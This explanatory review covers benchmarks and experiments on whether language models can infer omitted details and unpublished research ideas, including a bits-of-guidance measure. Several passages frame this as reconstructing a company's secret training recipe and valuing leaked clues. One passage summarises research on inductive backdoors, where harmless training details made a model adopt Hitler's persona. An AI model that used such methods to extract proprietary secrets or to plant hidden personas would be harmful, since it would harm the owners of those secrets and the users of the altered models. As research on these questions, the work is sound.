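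The choice affects whether the comparison is fair. If each expert had 10 million parameters, the ordinary layer would have 30 million with the shared expert included and 20 million without it, and the smaller layer would probably be easier to beat. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had been told about the gap, asked whether the phrase included the shared expert, the gating network or only the chosen experts. That question counted as a success because a direct answer would resolve the ambiguity. DeepSeek-V3.2 did not have to work out the documented answer, which was the shared expert plus the two chosen ones.

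A model can ask a good question about a missing detail and still not find the answer, even when the paper contains it. In another test, Ma and colleagues used 20 gaps whose answers were in the original papers. They told GPT-5.6-Sol what was missing and had it write an instruction on what to look for. A second run of the same model then searched the paper. This run found the right detail in nine cases, but cited a passage that supported its answer in only five of those.

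### How paper-to-code systems fill gaps

An agent writing a program has to fill some gaps, because the code must do something at each step. *PaperCompiler* (Liu, Pham and Yoon, 2026) presents a system that tries to track what it is making up. Before writing any code, the system labels each detail as supported by the source paper, inferred, described in another source, or unresolved. It then turns the details into requirements, assigns each one to a file, and lists simplifications that the code must avoid.

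Liu and colleagues compared this system with an earlier one, PaperCoder, on 90 machine-learning papers. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the programs, and a version of the same model scored them from 1 to 5 against the original authors' code. PaperCoder's programs scored 3.65, and this system's scored 4.15. The share of the judge's criticisms that concerned a missing core component fell from 12.3% to 6.8%, while the share about invented details of outside procedures rose slightly, from 3.0% to 3.7%.

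Part of this improvement came from the new system preserving more of the details that papers state. For example, one paper states that its method builds a separate component for every valid way of grouping certain indices, but PaperCoder's program used only one grouping. Preserving such details helps with faithful implementation but isn't evidence that the system guesses unstated ones well.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that when the text omits a detail, the system may fall back on what the underlying model learned in training. They did not measure how often those guesses were right. Labelling a detail as inferred lets human readers see what to check, but it doesn't make the inference more accurate.

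A judge that sees only the paper can't check such guesses either, because any guess consistent with the text looks acceptable. The new system's programs scored 4.78 when the judge had only the paper and 4.15 when it also had the authors' code. Unstated choices may explain some of the difference. In a smaller test on nine papers, Liu and colleagues removed the step that gives each file only the details relevant to it. The score based on the paper alone rose from 4.57 to 4.72, while the score against the authors' code fell from 4.38 to 4.11.

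Li and colleagues tried to improve the guesses by giving their system, PaperRepro, more evidence. It reads the code of related papers, runs and corrects its own program, and applies practices learned from reproducing a separate set of papers in the same field. On 40 recent papers, the performance of its programs differed from that of the official code by 10.0% on average. Programs from the best rival system, which also used Claude Opus 4.5, differed by an average of 34.7%.

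Running the program mattered most. Without that step, the difference grew to about 50% in the two fields where Li and colleagues tested this, partly because a crashed program counted as a 100% difference. Without the learned habits, the difference was 37% to 39%, which suggests that a field's conventions fill many gaps.

At least 70% of the system's first drafts in those fields consisted of code reused or adapted from related papers. In one case, the system had to decide how to build a graph linking similar products. One related paper built its graph once and kept it fixed, while another kept updating it. The system had a simple rule that favoured closely related papers and code it could reuse unchanged. This rule was enough to lead it to the fixed graph, which matched the official code.

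The 10.0% figure describes a functional match, not the share of missing details that the system recovered. The system also compared its results with the published ones while correcting its program and could keep making changes until the two were close, so several wrong details could cancel out.

### Supplying the answer unaided

Direct tests of inference are hard to find. Two of them are side experiments by Ma and colleagues, both with GPT-5.6-Sol.

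In one experiment, the model rewrote 50 descriptions with real gaps to make them ready to implement. People who didn't know how each version had been produced judged that the model had recovered the missing detail in 14% of cases, and that 14% of the descriptions were ready to implement. When the model was also told what the gap was and given the correct answer, both figures rose to 98%.

This jump shows that the model could write a complete description once it had the information. It is little evidence of whether the model could infer that information, because the model only had to put a supplied answer in the right place. Ma and colleagues present the result as an upper limit on what clarification could achieve.

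The 14% is more informative, but it doesn't measure how accurately the model guesses. Only 6% of the unaided descriptions contained an unsupported assumption, so the model seems to have left the gap open in most cases. It might have done better if forced to choose.

Writing code does force the model to choose a detail. In the other experiment, the model turned 20 of its own unaided descriptions, all with inserted gaps, into short programs. Only 30% (six programs) implemented the intended detail, although 70% ran. When the model was given the missing detail, 90% of the programs implemented it. Nine of the unaided programs passed all the tests written for them, so at least three passed with a different detail from the original.

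Ma and colleagues did not measure what a simple default guess would have scored in either experiment, so it is unclear whether 30% is a good result. Random guessing would fill ten of the 20 gaps correctly on average if each had two equally plausible fillings, but only two if each had ten, so the model's six correct answers would be poor in the first case and impressive in the second. With only 20 gaps, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

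The choice of gaps probably makes the 14% lower than it would be for typical omissions. People ask the authors about details they can't work out for themselves, so gaps that standard practice would fill are less likely to appear in online discussions. But many of the papers and their code were public before the model was trained, so it may have memorised some of the correct answers.

Some indirect evidence also suggests that models often fail to supply missing details. For example, DeepSeek-V3 did far better at restoring code after Xiang and colleagues added the information the papers left out.

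None of these experiments measures how often a model can guess an omitted learning rate, data-cleaning rule or laboratory protocol step. A suitable test would hide such details in many papers, ask the model for each one, and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common choice in similar work. If 70 of 100 papers used the same optimizer, always naming that optimizer would score 70%, and a model that scored 75% would add only five points. The other 30 papers would need a separate score, because the usual answer would be wrong for all of them.

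## Can models infer a finding from clues that do not state it?

Given the work that came before a finding, language models can often guess its general direction but seldom its mechanism. In a December 2026 test, the best system's proposals shared a direction with a later paper in 68% or 79% of cases, depending on which model scored them, but came close to the paper's mechanism in only 11% or 21%. The choice of clues also matters a great deal, because in most of these experiments a person or model with access to the finding picked them.

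A model can use the rest of a description to guess a missing threshold. But if the central idea is missing, the model has to build it from other people's work, and may not even have enough information to identify the problem the idea solves.

### Working backwards from a known finding

The usual experiment is rediscovery. Experimenters choose a published finding, give a model only material that predates it, and compare the model's proposals with the finding. A judge model normally makes the comparison.

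In the 1980s, Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another linked viscous blood to Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers lose their blood supply in the cold. He proposed fish oil as a treatment. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a classic case of joining separate bodies of research.

If an experimenter turned this finding into a test, a model that was given the two facts side by side and told to combine them would almost certainly succeed. A model given 50 abstracts, with the two facts in different ones, would have 1,225 pairs of abstracts to consider, most of them useless. A model given only the question of how to treat Raynaud's syndrome would also have to work out that blood viscosity was worth investigating. These tests differ in difficulty even though the finding is the same, so a success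 rate means little unless it is reported with the information the model received.

Results also depend on how strictly answers are scored. A lenient judge might accept "Something that thins the blood might help" because it is close to Swanson's idea. A strict judge might reject a sensible proposal for a different treatment, even though earlier research can support several good ideas and the published one is just the one somebody pursued.

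### Picking inspirations from a list

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchBench*, split discovery into three tasks: retrieving the earlier ideas that inspired a hypothesis, composing the hypothesis from them, and ranking it against alternatives. They argue that a system that did all three perfectly would make the discovery. Their example is backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. The research question was how to adjust a multi-layer network automatically, and the inspiration was the chain rule from calculus.

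The benchmark covers 1,386 papers in 12 disciplines, all published in 2024 or later. A language model read each paper and extracted its question, a survey of earlier methods, its main hypothesis and usually two or three inspirations. Each inspiration is represented by the title and abstract of a cited paper. PhD students checked 62 of these extractions and found 91.9% free of major errors.

In the retrieval test, a model received the question, the survey and about 75 candidate papers, including the true inspirations. The other candidates were split equally among closely related papers, papers from the same discipline and papers from unrelated disciplines. The model picked three papers from each group of 15, then three from the 15 that remained. A true inspiration had a 45.7% chance of being in GPT-4o's final three, compared with 11.9% for the smallest model tested and 4% for random picks.

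This result is from early 2025, and GPT-4o is now far behind the best models. It was impressive at the time, but the list made the job easier. The list was certain to contain the right papers, and most of the wrong ones were easy to rule out. GPT-4o's final three included 10% of the closely related decoys but less than 0.5% of the others. Picking at random from only the related papers would find about 11% of the inspirations, which is probably a fairer baseline than 4%.

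A real literature is also much bigger than 75 papers. The top 4% of a million papers is 40,000, which form about 800 million pairs.

Liu and colleagues find the retrieval scores surprising because an inspiration is supposed to be something nobody has yet connected with the question. But the true inspirations all came from papers that the target paper cited, and some may have looked relevant to anyone who read the question. GPT-4o's score ranged from 35% in physics to 75% in energy science, so the connections may be much more obvious in some fields than in others. In 56% of the retrieval errors that Liu and colleagues sampled, the model had based relevance on overlap in titles or abstracts, not on the conceptual link.

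Memorisation probably explains little of the result. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, before any of the papers appeared, and it scored 45.2% on those published after July 2024.

In the composition test, models received the true inspirations and had to write a hypothesis from them. A judge model scored each hypothesis on how many of the original's key points (usually three at most) it used in the same way. Qwen Plus scored highest, with 57% of the maximum, followed by GPT-4o with 53%. On this scale, 40% means one key point was used as in the original and 60% means two were, so the models typically missed part of the idea even when given the right inspirations.

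The ranking test asked models to choose between the real hypothesis and an alternative built partly from wrong or incomplete inspirations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the real one 82% of the time and GPT-4o 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Many models tended to favour whichever hypothesis came first. GPT-4o chose the real one regardless of order in only 27% of pairs.

Errors at each stage compound. If a hypothesis needs two inspirations and the chances of finding them are independent, GPT-4o would have both in its final three about 21% of the time (0.457²). It would then have to combine them correctly and rank the result above its other ideas.

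### Two papers and the idea that joins them

GIANTS removes the search altogether. He-Yueya and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read about 17,000 papers. For each one, it picked two earlier papers whose ideas the paper combined (its "parents") and explained the combination. Gemini 3 Pro then rewrote each explanation as an insight that could be understood on its own. The tested model receives summaries of the two parents and has to produce the insight. A judge model scores how similar its answer is to the original insight, from 1 to 10.

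The parent papers can reveal much of the finding. In an illustration by He-Yueya and colleagues, one parent paper shows that neural networks can predict promising actions, and the other shows that a program can improve by playing against itself. The target is the idea behind AlphaGo, which combined the two to play Go better than any human. Someone who knew to combine those two papers would already have most of the idea.

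Even so, the models did poorly. The small open model Qwen3-4B averaged 4.75, which on the judge's scale roughly means it got the topic right but missed the core contribution. The much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well.

He-Yueya and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on the task, using similarity to the real insight as the reward, to produce GIANTS-4B. It scored about 35% higher than Gemini 3 Pro. If Gemini 3 Pro scored close to 4.75, GIANTS-4B would have scored about 6.4. The training examples came only from language-processing papers published before July 2023, but the model also improved in fields such as physics and economics. Its lead was 34% on papers whose parent papers were not among the training examples.

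Some of this gain could come from learning the style of the target insights or the sort of answer a judge model scores highly, but two results suggest that these don't explain all of it. Training the same model to imitate the target insights directly, which should also teach it their style, helped only slightly. Two PhD students also judged GIANTS-4B's insights closer to the target than the original model's in 89.7% of comparisons, although they looked at only 30 pairs.

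The low scores of untrained models may therefore underestimate what a model could do after training on this kind of task. Memorisation is harder to rule out than in ResearchBench, because the test papers are newer than those used for the extra training but not necessarily newer than everything in the original training data of Qwen3-4B or Gemini.

### Starting from a bibliography

Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, give the model all the earlier work a paper cites instead of two chosen parents. Their benchmark uses 643 papers from the oral presentations at ICML 2026 and from five *Nature* journals covering astronomy, chemistry, materials, medicine and physics. For each paper, they collect the titles and abstracts of its references and discard any that lack a date or did not appear before the paper. The model never sees the paper itself. It proposes five different hypotheses,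 and other models judge whether each one matches the paper's idea.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the seven models tested, with 13.3% of its hypotheses matching. Qwen3.7-Max came last with 5.9%. Machine learning was the hardest field for every model, and Claude Opus 4.8's rate there was 8.2%.

Models do better if only one of five guesses has to be right. With the best model in each field, at least one hypothesis matched for 55% of papers. An outsider might therefore find the right idea more than half the time if testing all five were easy, but would need some way to choose if they could pursue only one.

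Chen and colleagues also tested a procedure that helps select hypotheses. The four strongest models each propose five hypotheses, criticise one another's and revise their own. A tournament then reduces the 20 candidates to five, still without access to the web or the answer. The share of matching hypotheses rose to 36.0%, about 2.4 times the best single model's. But the share of papers with at least one match rose only from 55% to 57%.

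On papers where the procedure got any match, about 62% of its hypotheses matched, compared with about 26% for the best single model. It seems to concentrate on good ideas that a single model would already have listed, and seldom finds ideas that the single models miss. That would still be valuable to somebody who has to choose one hypothesis.

Part of the gain may be an artefact of the judging. The final hypotheses averaged 114 words, twice as long as those from the single models, and a longer text gives a judge more to match. The judging panels also differed slightly between the two conditions, and Chen and colleagues have not yet checked the judges' verdicts against human verdicts.

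A paper's bibliography is a strong clue to its finding, because researchers compile it after they have the idea. The reference list of a paper proposing fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome would probably include articles on fish oil, blood viscosity and the syndrome, and nothing on thousands of other treatments. A model trying to reconstruct a company's secret method wouldn't have this clue, because the company doesn't publish a list of the sources it used.

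Most of the matches don't seem to come from recall of the target papers. A model's training data contains little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff, and Chen and colleagues estimate that the latest cutoff among these models was 22 March 2026. On the 236 papers first made public after that date, the best single model averaged about 12%, compared with 15% on the full set, and the tournament procedure averaged 31%. The later papers also differ in other ways, such as their mix of fields, so the drop doesn't measure memorisation exactly.

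### The right direction and the wrong mechanism

A yes-or-no match doesn't show how close a proposal came to the target paper. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from ResearchBench's) uses a finer scale. A proposal scores 1 if it shares the target paper's research direction but uses a different mechanism, 2 if the key mechanism is the same or closely related, and 3 if both the problem and the mechanism are substantially the same.

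They also give weaker clues. The system receives only the name of a field within AI, such as knowledge distillation, and a date. It can search earlier literature but has no bibliography or parent papers to guide its search.

| Test | What the model receives | Who chose the clues | What the model must work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchBench retrieval (Liu and colleagues) | A question, a survey and about 75 candidate papers | A language model that had read the target paper, with decoys added | Which candidates inspired the hypothesis |
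| GIANTS (He-Yueya and colleagues) | Summaries of two parent papers | A language model that had read the target paper | How the two ideas combine |
| Reconstruction (Chen and colleagues) | Titles and abstracts of earlier references | The target paper's authors | The problem, the useful references and the idea |
| InsightPro (Liu and colleagues) | A field, a date and searchable earlier literature | The tested system, by searching | The problem, where to look and the idea |

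InsightPro's test has 69 target papers, and each system could submit up to ten proposals. With GPT-6 Astra as the judge, the best system reached the right direction for 79% of papers and the right mechanism for 21%. With Claude Opus 5.5 judging the same proposals, these figures were 68% and 11%. None of the nine rival systems, which used the same underlying models, exceeded 11% for mechanism with either judge.

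The 79% is less impressive than it sounds because ten proposals within one named field would probably include one in the same direction as a real paper fairly often, even without much insight. The mechanism is usually the part that matters to somebody trying to reconstruct a withheld method, and the system missed it for about four papers in five on the more generous count.

The best system's advantage comes from a database that condenses 256,227 AI papers into short statements of findings and unsolved problems. When the researchers replaced it with a search of the papers themselves, the right-direction rate was only 48% or 36%, depending on the judge. The database's effect on mechanisms is unclear. A single-agent version with the database scored higher than the paper search when GPT-6 Astra was the judge (19% against 11%) but slightly lower when Claude Opus 5.5 was (7% against 8%).

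The underlying models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, may have seen some target papers in training. Researchers can avoid this problem by using models trained only on text older than those papers. The four tests in the table also have large gaps between levels of help, whereas *Priced Guidance* measures help in bits.

### Scoring without a single right answer

Any test that compares proposals with one published finding penalises good ideas that the original researchers didn't have. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents HypoArena, a benchmark that avoids this by using no single reference answer. Its 988 cases come from research papers, financial analyses, accident investigations and similar documents. One language-model agent rewrites each document to keep the facts and remove the conclusions, and another checks that the rewritten version doesn't reveal them.

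A model might receive fragments of server logs and a record of sudden errors. It should propose testable explanations, such as a memory leak or two programs blocking each other. A judge model then compares two models' proposals for the same case on criteria such as how well the facts support them, and a statistical model turns many of these comparisons into a ranking.

Zhong and colleagues also included the conclusions from the original documents as an anonymous entry. These conclusions ranked fourth of 16, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and won 57.8% of their comparisons. So the judge often preferred a model's hypotheses to the experts' conclusions.

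The judge chose the proposal that was more convincing on the evidence supplied, without testing which was true, so its choices don't establish that the leading models propose hypotheses as good as the experts'. Experts sometimes reach a less obvious conclusion from evidence that emerged only in later investigation, and such a conclusion could easily lose to a more conventional one.

HypoArena is therefore suited to measuring whether a model proposes sensible lines of investigation, but poorly suited to measuring reconstruction, because a model could win most of its comparisons without proposing the actual cause of an accident or the actual design of a withheld method. A better measure of reconstruction is whether the model's list includes the right answer, and how many items someone would have to test before reaching it.

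### A finding that nobody had published

In early 2025, Google's AI co-scientist proposed a biological mechanism that a group at Imperial College London had already found in the laboratory but not published. Of the cases here, this is the closest to a real withheld finding, because the model couldn't have learned the final result from published text.

The finding concerns phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a tail that attaches to particular bacteria and a shell that contains DNA. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, make their own shells and travel between bacteria inside them. cf-PICIs are found in many species, which was puzzling because a phage's tail normally fits only a narrow range of hosts. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) showed that cf-PICIs take tails from phages of unrelated species and so reach hosts that they otherwise couldn't.

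*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents built on Google's Gemini models. Some generate hypotheses, while others criticise them, rank them in a tournament and revise them. The agents can also search the web.

The Imperial group asked Google's AI co-scientist how cf-PICIs could spread across bacterial species. They used a short prompt, according to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*. José Penadés, one of the group's leaders, and his colleagues report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their own finding that cf-PICIs hijack the tails of diverse phages. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his research, and the company replied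 that it did not.

But the system could draw on more than a short question. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* lists web search, research papers, databases and private documents that people submitted manually. New Scientist's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* reported that the material included a 2023 paper by the same group. That paper described how this family of elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature".

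The 2023 paper had already disclosed the tail-stealing, which is a serious objection to the headline claim that an AI solved in two days what had taken scientists ten years. At the time, the researchers thought the elements could use only tails from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the elements could also pick up tails floating outside cells. The system still had to infer that the tails could come from a wider range of phages. New Scientist suggests that it may have made this inference because it missed the apparent limitation that had held the researchers back.

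Penadés accepts much of this. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told New Scientist, and he credited the system with putting them together. He also said that none of the other AI systems his group tried found the answer, and that some failed even when given the paper describing it. If those systems were tested fairly, the remaining step was not trivial for the models of the time.

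The case is convincing evidence that a system can make the final inference to an unpublished result when it has most of the necessary information and a well-chosen question. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because the Imperial group picked one problem and their question directed the system to the part of the biology where the answer lay. The ten years also included laboratory work to establish that the mechanism was real, which the system did not do.

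### Clues scattered through training data

The models in all these tests could read or search for their clues when they answered. Models can also encounter clues earlier, scattered across documents in their training data. This matters to developers who remove dangerous information from that data, because the remaining documents may still imply it.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can infer a fact that no training document states. In one task, they gave a model extra training on statements of the distance between a known city and an unknown one, identified only by a label such as "City 50337". They then asked the model about the unknown city without including any of the distances in the prompt.

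Suppose the unknown city is Paris, and one training example gives its distance from New York as about 5,850 km. The city could then be anywhere on a large circle that also passes through Lima. A second example gives its distance from Tokyo as about 9,700 km, which rules out Lima and leaves two points, one in Paris and the other in the open Pacific. Neither example identifies the city by itself, but a model could identify it by combining both with its knowledge of geography.

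The trained model could say that the unknown city was Paris, and answer other questions about it, without writing out any intermediate reasoning. In other tasks, models that had seen only individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models that had seen only a function's inputs and outputs could define the function. The ability was unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated patterns.

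The Paris task was easier in one way than inferring a new method. The model already knew about Paris, so the extra training only had to connect a new label with something familiar. The same is true of a later experiment in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, where Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 90 harmless personal details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single detail identifies him, but the trained model adopted his persona. A model has no such prior knowledge of a method that nobody outside a company has seen.

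Combining two new facts from separate documents is harder for models. For example, one training document might state that Ana is married to Tomas and another that Tomas was born in Lisbon, and the model is then asked where Ana's husband was born. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) trained models including GPT-4o on invented facts like these. The models failed to combine two invented facts when they had to answer immediately, but could succeed when one of the facts came from their original training. In an earlier version of the work, they also succeeded when both facts appeared in the same document or in the prompt, or when they could write out their reasoning.

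An agent with a search tool can avoid much of this difficulty by finding the relevant documents and reasoning about them in writing. But having the right documents is not enough to infer a research idea, because two papers can be combined in many ways, whereas Ana's husband has only one birthplace. Given summaries of both papers, the untrained models in GIANTS mostly missed the real combination. An outsider's agent would also have to choose which documents to combine. GIANTS skips this step, and a bibliography makes it much easier.

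## How much guidance does a model need to reach an unseen idea?

The best models need about 70 bits of well-chosen guidance to reach the central idea of a typical new deep-learning paper. That is as much information as the results of 70 coin flips. In October 2026, Wen and colleagues measured this by having models ask multiple-choice questions about papers they hadn't seen, and counting more bits for surprising answers than for predictable ones. They call the total the compression cost. Unlike the help from a bibliography or a pair of parent papers, this guidance is measured in bits.

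### Paying for answers

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Less likely answers carry more. An answer to which the listener had given a probability of 1/4 carries two bits, and one with a probability of 1/8 carries three. In general:

$$\text{information in an answer with probability } p = -\log_2 p \text{ bits}$$

An answer that the listener was already 90% sure of carries only 0.15 bits. The bits from several answers add up because their probabilities multiply. For example, two answers with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/8 carry 2 and 3 bits, and their joint probability is 1/32, which is 5 bits.

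In Wen and colleagues' method, Priced Guidance, the model being tested (the generator) asks a question, lists the possible answers and gives them probabilities that must add up to one. A second model (the guide), which has a summary of the target paper, picks one of the listed answers. That answer counts against the generator as a number of bits, which is higher for answers the generator rated less probable. The generator then asks another question or proposes an idea. The scoring encourages honest probabilities, because putting too much on one answer raises the number of bits for all the others.

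A judge model checks whether the proposed idea matches the target. If the judge would accept the same proposal only some of the time, that also adds bits to the generator's total. A proposal that passes two of three evaluations adds 0.58 bits.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the method with ResNet, a design for image-recognition networks, using made-up probabilities. The generator's first question is which field the idea belongs to, with probabilities of 45% for language processing, 30% for computer vision and 25% for robotics. The guide selects computer vision, which takes 1.74 bits. Two more answers bring the total to 7.38 bits. The generator then produces the ResNet idea, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past the layer, so the layer only has to learn what to change in that input.

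### From bits to a chance of success

Running a model many times without guidance and counting the successes directly measures its chance of reaching an idea unaided. If that chance is one in a billion, a single success takes about a billion runs. A guided run gives a lower limit on the chance with far less compute.

Suppose the generator works without the guide and picks each answer at random using its own stated probabilities. In the ResNet example, it has a 30% chance of picking computer vision and a 2% chance of then picking the same two answers as the guide, or 0.6% in total (2<sup>−7.38</sup>). If it picks them, it proposes the same idea as before, because the guide's answers were the only help it had. Its chance of reaching the idea without guidance is therefore at least 0.6%, and could be higher because other answers might also lead to the idea.

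Wen and colleagues prove the general version:

$$P(\text{success without guidance}) \geq \mathbb{E}\left[2^{-K}\right]$$

Here $K$ is the total number of bits counted for a guided run, including the judge's part, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all guided runs, which differ because the models behave partly at random. The proof follows the ResNet argument. If all the generator's other random choices are held fixed, the chance of drawing the guide's answers and then passing the judge is exactly $2^{-K}$. Other routes to the idea can only increase the chance of reaching it. Averaging over the random choices gives the theorem.

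Runs that need few bits of guidance contribute most to that average. If half of the guided runs need 10 bits and the other half need 30, the lower limit is about 1 in 2,000. Applying the formula to the average of 20 bits gives a valid but much weaker limit of about 1 in a million.

The theorem holds for any guide that communicates only by choosing answers, however capable it is. The unguided generator generates and answers the same kinds of questions and does the same amount of reasoning as the guided one, so the method doesn't count the benefit of thinking in steps as guidance.

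### A run that cost 64 bits

One target paper, from March 2026, presents SkillNet, a system for collecting and organising skills that AI agents can reuse. The generator was Anthropic's Fable 5. Like every generator in the study, it started with a map of 3,035 deep-learning topics and a list of 11 types of contribution, such as a new method or a dataset. It could then ask about one aspect of the idea, try to name a missing concept, or submit its proposals.

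The first 11.9 bits of guidance placed SkillNet in research on memory and knowledge for language agents. By 32.8 bits, the generator had narrowed its proposal to a library of reusable skills. At 48.2 bits, it described a shared hub where a language model checks the skills that agents contribute. The looser of two judges accepted this version, although it still lacked SkillNet's way of organising skills. Further answers led the generator to the phrase "skill ontology", a structured map of skills and the relations between them, at 62.0 bits. The stricter judge accepted its proposal at 64.1 bits.

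For this run, $2^{-K}$ is about 1 in 20 billion billion. The proposal left out a substantial part of the real system, the automatic creation of skills from sources such as code repositories and documents. The judge still accepted the proposal because it had the main object and its organising principle.

### The test on 87 papers

The main test used papers that topped Hugging Face's daily list of AI papers between May and September 2026. To exclude papers that the models already knew, Wen and colleagues gave each model a title, without any subtitle, and asked what the paper had done. They dropped any paper for which a model's answer scored at least 80 out of 100 for agreement with the real summary. In a check on 849 papers going back to 2023, Opus 5's average score fell from 88 for November 2025 to 53 for December, so the test papers came out well after its memory of the literature began to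 fade. On the 87 papers they kept, the models averaged between 1.5 and 27. (The published scores are for Fable 5, although its successor, Fable 5.1, took the test.)

A proposal passes the looser judge if it addresses the same specific problem as the original with the same type of contribution and makes as much sense, even if its mechanism differs. The stricter judge also requires the mechanism or organising principle that defines the original work. GPT-5.5 was the judge in both cases, and Fable 5 was always the guide. The table gives results under the stricter judge.

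| Generator | Bits needed to reach half of the papers | Bits needed to reach 80% | Papers reached at any cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 69.9 | 104.3 | 71 |
| Opus 5 | 70.4 | 141.3 | 74 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.6 | 111.0 | 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.7 | 141.9 | 76 |
| GLM 5.3 | 102.4 | Not reached | 56 |

The top three models are effectively tied at the median. When Wen and colleagues ran Opus 5 twice on a separate set of 40 papers, its medians were 72.4 and 77.5 bits, which differ by more than the medians of the top three do. The gaps are larger at 80%, where Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra clearly lead Opus 5.

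An ensemble that picks Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra at random for each attempt needed a median of only 55.8 bits. For any paper, the ensemble needs at most 1.6 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 3) more than whichever model needs the fewest, and that model varies a lot between papers. For a paper on turning written specifications into small neural networks, Opus 5 needed 141.3 bits, Fable 5.1 needed 72.8 and GPT-6 Astra needed 40.2. Some of this variation is luck, since combining two runs of Opus 5 also lowered its median slightly. Mixing models lowered the median by 14 bits, which raises the lower limit on the chance of success about 18,000-fold, but only to around 1 in 60 quadrillion.

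Models need much less information to reach an idea than to reproduce the text describing it. GLM 5.3 needed a median of 1,147 bits to reproduce a target paper's summary word for word, about 11 times what it needed to reach the idea. Most of the information in a summary therefore concerns wording and detail that the judge ignores.

### Where the bits went

Opus 5 reached the ideas of 74 papers under the stricter judge, using an average of 72.2 bits of guidance per paper. Of these, 43.7 bits went to naming missing concepts, 11.6 to finding the topic and 3.5 to identifying the type of contribution. The rest went to other questions, corrections, retries and submissions.

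To name a concept, the generator first produces a question about what kind of thing is missing and then a list of 64 phrases. If none of them is right, the guide can reveal the first two letters of the missing phrase. Opus 5 needed letters for only a fifth of its phrases, but those phrases accounted for 45% of the guidance used to name concepts.

Opus 5 needed another 15.4 bits of guidance on average to get from the right direction to the right mechanism, on top of the 56.8 bits it had already received. The extra bits lower the upper limit on the chance of success by a factor of about 43,000.

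The DelTA paper illustrates the difference. It addresses training language models with a reward that arrives only at the end of a long answer, which makes it hard to tell which words contributed to the result. Given 21.6 bits of guidance, Opus 5 proposed generating extra continuations from points within an answer to see how often each led to success. The looser judge accepted this, although DelTA uses a different mechanism. Given 46.4 bits, the model proposed comparing how each word would change the model's weights with the changes associated with successful and failed answers, and the stricter judge accepted it.

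### A report that defeated every model

None of the five models passed even the looser judge on the technical report for Kimi K3, an open language model. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the report's combination of many new techniques, all of which a proposal would have to cover. On a report about training DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend hardware, all five failed the stricter judge, but at least one passed the looser one. Length doesn't seem to explain the difficulty, since the amount of guidance a model needed didn't correlate significantly with the length of a paper or its summary.

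Each run had a spending limit of $50 for the generator and $15 each for the guide and the judge, so the failed runs might have succeeded if they had been longer.

A company's full recipe for training a model probably looks more like the Kimi K3 report than like a paper with one central idea. If a recipe has six unusual parts and each takes 15 bits to identify, identifying all six takes 90 bits, even for a model that has been given the recipe's purpose. The total would be lower if identifying one part made the others easier to guess.

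### What a leaked clue is worth

The theorem also suggests a way to measure how much a leak helps. Suppose one of the generator's questions is whether a secret method uses technique A, B or something else, and the generator gives the true answer a probability of 1/8. The guide's answer would then supply three bits of information. If a job advert or a conference talk has already revealed the answer, the guide no longer has to supply those bits, and the lower limit on the probability of reaching the idea by that route rises eightfold. This is an inference from the theorem, since Wen and colleagues did not test leaked clues.

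A clue that raises the probability of the true answer from 1/8 to 1/2 saves two bits, but leaves the answer uncertain. The saving depends on how much the clue changes the model's predictions, so a long statement that confirms what everyone assumed may save almost nothing, while a single unusual word could save ten bits or more. In the SkillNet run, getting from the shared hub to the phrase "skill ontology" took 13.8 bits. Leaking that phrase could have saved most of them and raised the limit several thousandfold, but the generator would still have needed about 50 bits to reach the rest of the idea.

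The information from separate clues can't always be added together, because two clues may overlap. Outsiders also usually know already what field a company's secret method belongs to and what kind of thing it is. Opus 5 needed an average of 15.1 bits for these two facts together, so subtracting them would leave about 57 of its 72 bits.

The clue may raise the actual chance of success by less than it raises the limit. Suppose the question above comes up in every run, and a model reaches the idea in 1% of unguided runs. If it picks the correct answer one time in eight and succeeds only after doing so, the clue raises its success rate to 8%. If half of its successes come after a wrong answer that it later corrects, the clue raises the rate only to 4%.

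A few bits of guidance can help a model answer ordinary test questions, but it is easy to overestimate how much they help. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempt a problem, ask the larger Claude Opus 4.5 ten yes-or-no questions, and then revise its answer. Opus could see the correct solution. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially could not, Haiku corrected between 23% and 72% of its wrong answers on easier benchmarks and between 7% and 38% on harder ones.

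Haiku made much of this improvement without outside information. When it answered its own questions, it fixed 19% of its errors on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 23% when Opus answered them. On short programming tasks, the figures were 36% and 38%. In 31% of the successful cases with Opus, every answer was "yes", so the checking alone seems to have been enough. If Haiku could predict those answers, each carried less than one bit of information.

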